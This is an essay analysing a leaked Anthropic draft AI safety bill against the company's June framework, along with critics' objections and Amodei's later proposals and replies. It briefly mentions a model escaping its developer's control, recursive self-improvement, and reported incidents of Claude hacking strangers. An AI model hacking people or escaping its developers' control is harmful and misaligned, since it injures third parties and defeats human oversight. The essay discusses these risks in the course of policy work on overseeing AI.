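The draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a Bloomberg report, gives the same figures. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the harm had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have had to make the case to a federal court, and no other agency or official could have suspended a model.

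The draft also required independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. According to Hashim, evaluators could certify themselves, and the draft set no standards for them.

| Subject | June framework | Leaked draft | Draft compared with framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | In line with SB 53 | SB 53's figures | Equal |
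| Grounds for blocking a model | A significant risk of catastrophe, or a missing or defective evaluation | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophe | Weaker |
| Who can block it | An agency, or a court if the agency asks | A court, if Commerce asks | Equal to the more cautious option |
| Evaluator's finding of danger | Enough for the agency to act on | Commerce must make a separate case, and the court owes the evaluator no deference | Weaker |
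| Evaluators' qualifications | Published standards, and possibly licences and government ratings | Registration and self-certification | Weaker |
| Evaluators' money | No financial interest in the developer; public or pooled funding encouraged | Developer may pay a fee that doesn't depend on the result | Weaker |
| Warning of imminent danger | No deadline for evaluators | Evaluators must tell Commerce within 72 hours | Stronger |
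| State laws displaced | Only specific functions, such as testing and reporting | Disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, plus state orders suspending a model | Weaker |
| Lawsuits under state common law | Survive | Survive | Equal |
| Keeping the rules current | Yearly review of who is covered, and possibly new agency rules | Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or for safe models | Weaker |

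The worst mismatch is with Anthropic's own June test for preemption, under which a federal bill should override state laws only if it met the framework's strongest measures. The draft left out the framework's government ratings, its standards for evaluators and the power to act on an evaluator's finding, so by that test it should not have overridden any state law.

Hashim thought the draft was otherwise much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but said it improved on that bill in three areas: company security, automated AI research, and containment failures, in which a model gets out of the environment its developer meant to keep it in. The containment rules may also have gone further than the June framework, which contained little about escapes that hurt nobody.

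### The objections and Anthropic's answers

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied on X a few days after the leak. He said congressional offices had wanted to see what the framework could look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the draft with a few of them. It did not contain everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the statement and answers it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

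Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI repeated a point he had made about the House draft, that without licences evaluators would compete to be the least demanding. Anthropic had raised the same concern in June, when it warned about "evaluator shopping" and suggested assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random. Cimino said the company would make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators. That is a real concession, but a federal standard would be simpler and would also protect people in states that never set their own.

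Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, said the bill made him "viscerally angry". He objected most to the instructions for the court. A judge would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model in use. Commerce would first have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, and few judges would ignore such proof. Still, the clause would let a developer's lawyers argue that a proven danger should be weighed against lost sales, and the government would have no matching clause to cite.

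Cimino answered that halting a model is a substantial power and courts should guard against its abuse, but that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. He compared the draft to laws that let officials act quickly against urgent dangers in workplaces or from chemicals. Mowshowitz thought this was a bad comparison because those dangers are of ordinary size, while losing control of an AI system might be impossible to undo. He also pointed out that under the workplace law the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wanted officials to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

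The weak rules on evaluators made the court requirement harder to meet. Mowshowitz expected that the evaluator a developer had picked would often be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Commerce would then have to build a detailed case on the findings of an evaluator with a commercial reason not to look closely, and the judge would not have to defer to those findings.

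Critics also thought the thresholds were too high. Cimino replied that Anthropic had taken them directly from California law, but added that it was probably time to reconsider them. The thresholds do come from California's SB 53, but that law uses them to determine which risks a developer has to plan for and write about, whereas the draft used them to determine when a court could stop a model. A threshold that is tolerable for a planning requirement can be much too high for an emergency power. For example, under the draft, a court could not have blocked a model that was about to help somebody kill forty people.

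Hashim found the draft's preemption provisions mostly similar to those of the FRONTIER Act, with child safety again left to the states. But Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model.

Cimino conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. As one example, he said states should keep a role in regulating a developer's capacity to shut a model down. That concession is limited, because requiring a company to be able to shut a model down is different from ordering it to do so. He also said preemption was common, as in nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. In both fields, though, a federal agency has to approve the reactor or device before anyone may use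 it. Anthropic's draft would have displaced state law without giving any agency that power.

Cimino's claim about Anthropic's record is also doubtful. He said that since 2024 the company had wanted Congress to override state safety laws only with "a very strong federal standard". But in 2025 Amodei said the company's "longstanding position" was to prefer a uniform federal approach, and he was willing to accept a federal standard limited to transparency.

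Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, objected that the rules could not change. She argued that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that can evolve. Under the draft, only Congress could have strengthened the rules, and it has been slow to pass even a first law on frontier safety. According to Hashim, Cimino suggested that later proposals would address some of the remaining problems.

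Hashim and Mowshowitz both thought Anthropic had written the draft to protect itself. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. The court clauses fit that view. The weak rules on evaluators fit it less well, because licensed evaluators would pose little danger to a company that mainly feared arbitrary officials. Those rules look more like an attempt to keep costs down, or like hasty drafting.

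### Would a court make the agency stricter?

In December Amodei gave another argument for going through the courts, in the long post on X that 凤凰网 translated. He argued that an agency with unlimited power over releases may become lax about what it approves because it doesn't have to follow a disciplined process. He said an agency that has to explain its decisions, for instance to a court, tends in practice to be stricter and more careful, so a law that sounds lenient might turn out to be strict. He described this as an observation but named no agency that had behaved either way.

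The general idea is reasonable. An agency that expects to defend its decisions has to gather evidence and treat similar cases alike, while an official with complete discretion can approve a friendly company's model with little scrutiny. But under the draft, Commerce would have had to justify blocking a model but not approving one. That would have made blocking harder without making approval more careful. Amodei's argument would better support a licensing system in which outsiders could challenge approvals in court, which Anthropic did not propose.

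An agency can respond to a demanding court by giving up instead of becoming more rigorous, as happened in chemical regulation, one of Cimino's comparisons. In 1989, after about ten years of work, the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of asbestos. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, ruling that the agency had not justified it well enough. The agency then went more than two decades without using the same power to ban another chemical. The parallel is loose because the asbestos ban was an ordinary rule, not an emergency order.

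Commerce's action against Fable 5 supports only half of Amodei's argument. The action was abrupt, which is a good reason to dislike unlimited discretion, but it was not lax. It was also a single decision against a company already fighting the administration, so it is weak evidence of how officials would treat a company they liked.

Lawmakers have options between giving an agency unlimited power and requiring a lawsuit. The FRONTIER Act would let the agency issue an emergency order first, with a hearing afterwards. Anthropic's own framework had similarly included temporary orders that would lapse unless a court upheld them. Either approach would require the agency to justify its order without leaving a dangerous model in use during the legal dispute.

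### Calvin's list

Soon after the leak, Calvin publicly asked what kind of company Anthropic was and listed nine things that troubled him. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and Amodei's long reply. Several items, such as Anthropic's deals for $500 billion worth of computing, were about the race to build AI. Three were directly about what Anthropic told lawmakers or owed them.

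Besides the draft bill, Calvin cited a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking strangers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not of "misaligned goals". Anthropic later retreated from that description. If lawmakers had believed the letter, they would have seen less need for rules on loss of control.

The third was Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", a separate document that it wrote to satisfy laws such as SB 53. Calvin called it weaker than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and said it contained nothing binding about models that Anthropic uses internally. If Calvin is right, the framework that SB 53 obliges Anthropic to follow is less demanding than its voluntary policy. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

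He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the bill and the letter better, and took responsibility for both. He then gave his own list of decisions that had lost the company money or political support, including its strong safeguards against biological misuse, its delay of Mythos, its dispute with the Pentagon and its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. He also wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 and was "not the limiting factor" in the final bill.

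Mowshowitz accepted that these decisions had been expensive. But most of them concern how Anthropic runs its business or what it wants done about China. They are good evidence that it will give up revenue for safety, but they don't explain why its draft bill was weaker than its published framework.

### The five measures of November

While the draft was circulating, Amodei (2026) made a much more ambitious proposal in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Cimino said these ideas were too new to be in the draft. That is plausible, since Mowshowitz also dates the draft's circulation to September, and turning an essay into legal text takes time.

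On 30 November Amodei published a sequel. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the danger from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five measures he wanted in legislation:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
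2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. One form would be a waiting period before a much more capable model could help to build its successors.
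5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The second measure alone went well beyond the leaked draft. It brought back licences for evaluators, extended the blocking power to models that are never released to the public, and changed the test for blocking a model from imminent catastrophe to unacceptable risk. Amodei still wanted a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but such a process could be much quicker than a lawsuit.

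Anthropic had already adopted parts of the list voluntarily. It waited 14 days after training each model before using it for research on future models, and it had postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The 14-day wait is a light burden, but a two-month delay is serious when competitors release new models every few weeks. A law would impose similar burdens on rivals, which would help Anthropic commercially. Amodei wanted a law because he thought a single company's refusal could put the public at risk however carefully the others behaved. He also wanted stricter export controls to keep China from catching up in the meantime.

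Reactions were mixed. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative magazine National Review, said Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complained that Amodei simply asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, called the essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably need an international agreement. He wants AI research paused as soon as possible to start negotiating one. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.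 They disagree about how dangerous the technology is and what China would do, so their disagreement isn't evidence that Amodei was insincere about the five measures.

The timing is harder to interpret. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and their leaders were promising AI legislation. Amodei may have asked for more because Congress could now pass more, which is the reason he gives for most of Anthropic's lobbying. A company that expected strict rules anyway would also have had good reason to propose its own.

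### Amodei's December reply

A week after the essay, Amodei defended Anthropic's record in the same post as his argument about courts. He was answering an article by a critic whom 凤凰网 does not name. Judging by his reply, the critic had argued that Anthropic's lobbying did not match its public proposals and that the company would not fight for the five measures.

Amodei said it would. He described the company's work on SB 1047, SB 53 and later state bills. He said the leaked draft began when some congressional offices asked Anthropic to put its framework into legal language, and that he told his staff to go ahead because he wanted to show the company was serious about the framework. He saw the draft as one small contribution to a long process, not as a complete bill or even an opening position for negotiations.

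He admitted and accepted responsibility for two mistakes: Anthropic had presented the text as what looked like a finished bill, and the preemption clauses were too broad. He had not read the draft. He wrote that if it had been a major effort to pass a law, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks talking to members of Congress, as he had done with SB 1047.

The admission about preemption is easy to check, since the draft is public and Cimino had already conceded much the same thing, but nobody outside Anthropic can verify Amodei's claim that he hadn't read the draft. The claim is somewhat more believable because it is unflattering, though it also distances him from the text. It is hard to reconcile with his statement that he wanted to show Congress how serious Anthropic was. The offices that received the draft couldn't have known whether Anthropic's chief executive had read it,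 and could reasonably have assumed it reflected what the company wanted. Any of them could confirm whether they had asked for it.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic was the first large AI company to support testing and auditing backed by a real power to block releases. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal would have let an agency block a release, so Amodei's claim is right only if he meant that Anthropic was the first to publish a detailed proposal, or the first to support the idea after OpenAI dropped it.

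Amodei's broadest claim was that Anthropic advocates the same things in private as it does in public. The leaked draft, the best test of that claim, contradicts it. Compared with the framework, the draft had broader preemption, required fewer qualifications of evaluators, and gave their findings less weight. Amodei's own admission about preemption also contradicts his claim. The Senate talks fit the claim better, since Anthropic's reported requests there were close to what it had published in June.

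Anthropic's published position has also changed. Amodei now wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. In June 2026 Anthropic still accepted a narrow limit on state laws in exchange for a strong federal law, and in 2025 a transparency law would have been enough. Each change left states more room to regulate. A company could therefore lobby for exactly what it had published at the time and still look inconsistent a year later.

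Amodei wasn't sure Anthropic would write legislative language again. He said it might instead offer lawmakers an informal framework, and that it would support bills or suggest amendments depending on how well the bills matched the five measures. That promise will be easier to check if Anthropic publishes its letters on particular bills, as it did with SB 1047, than if it again shares its wording confidentially with a few offices.
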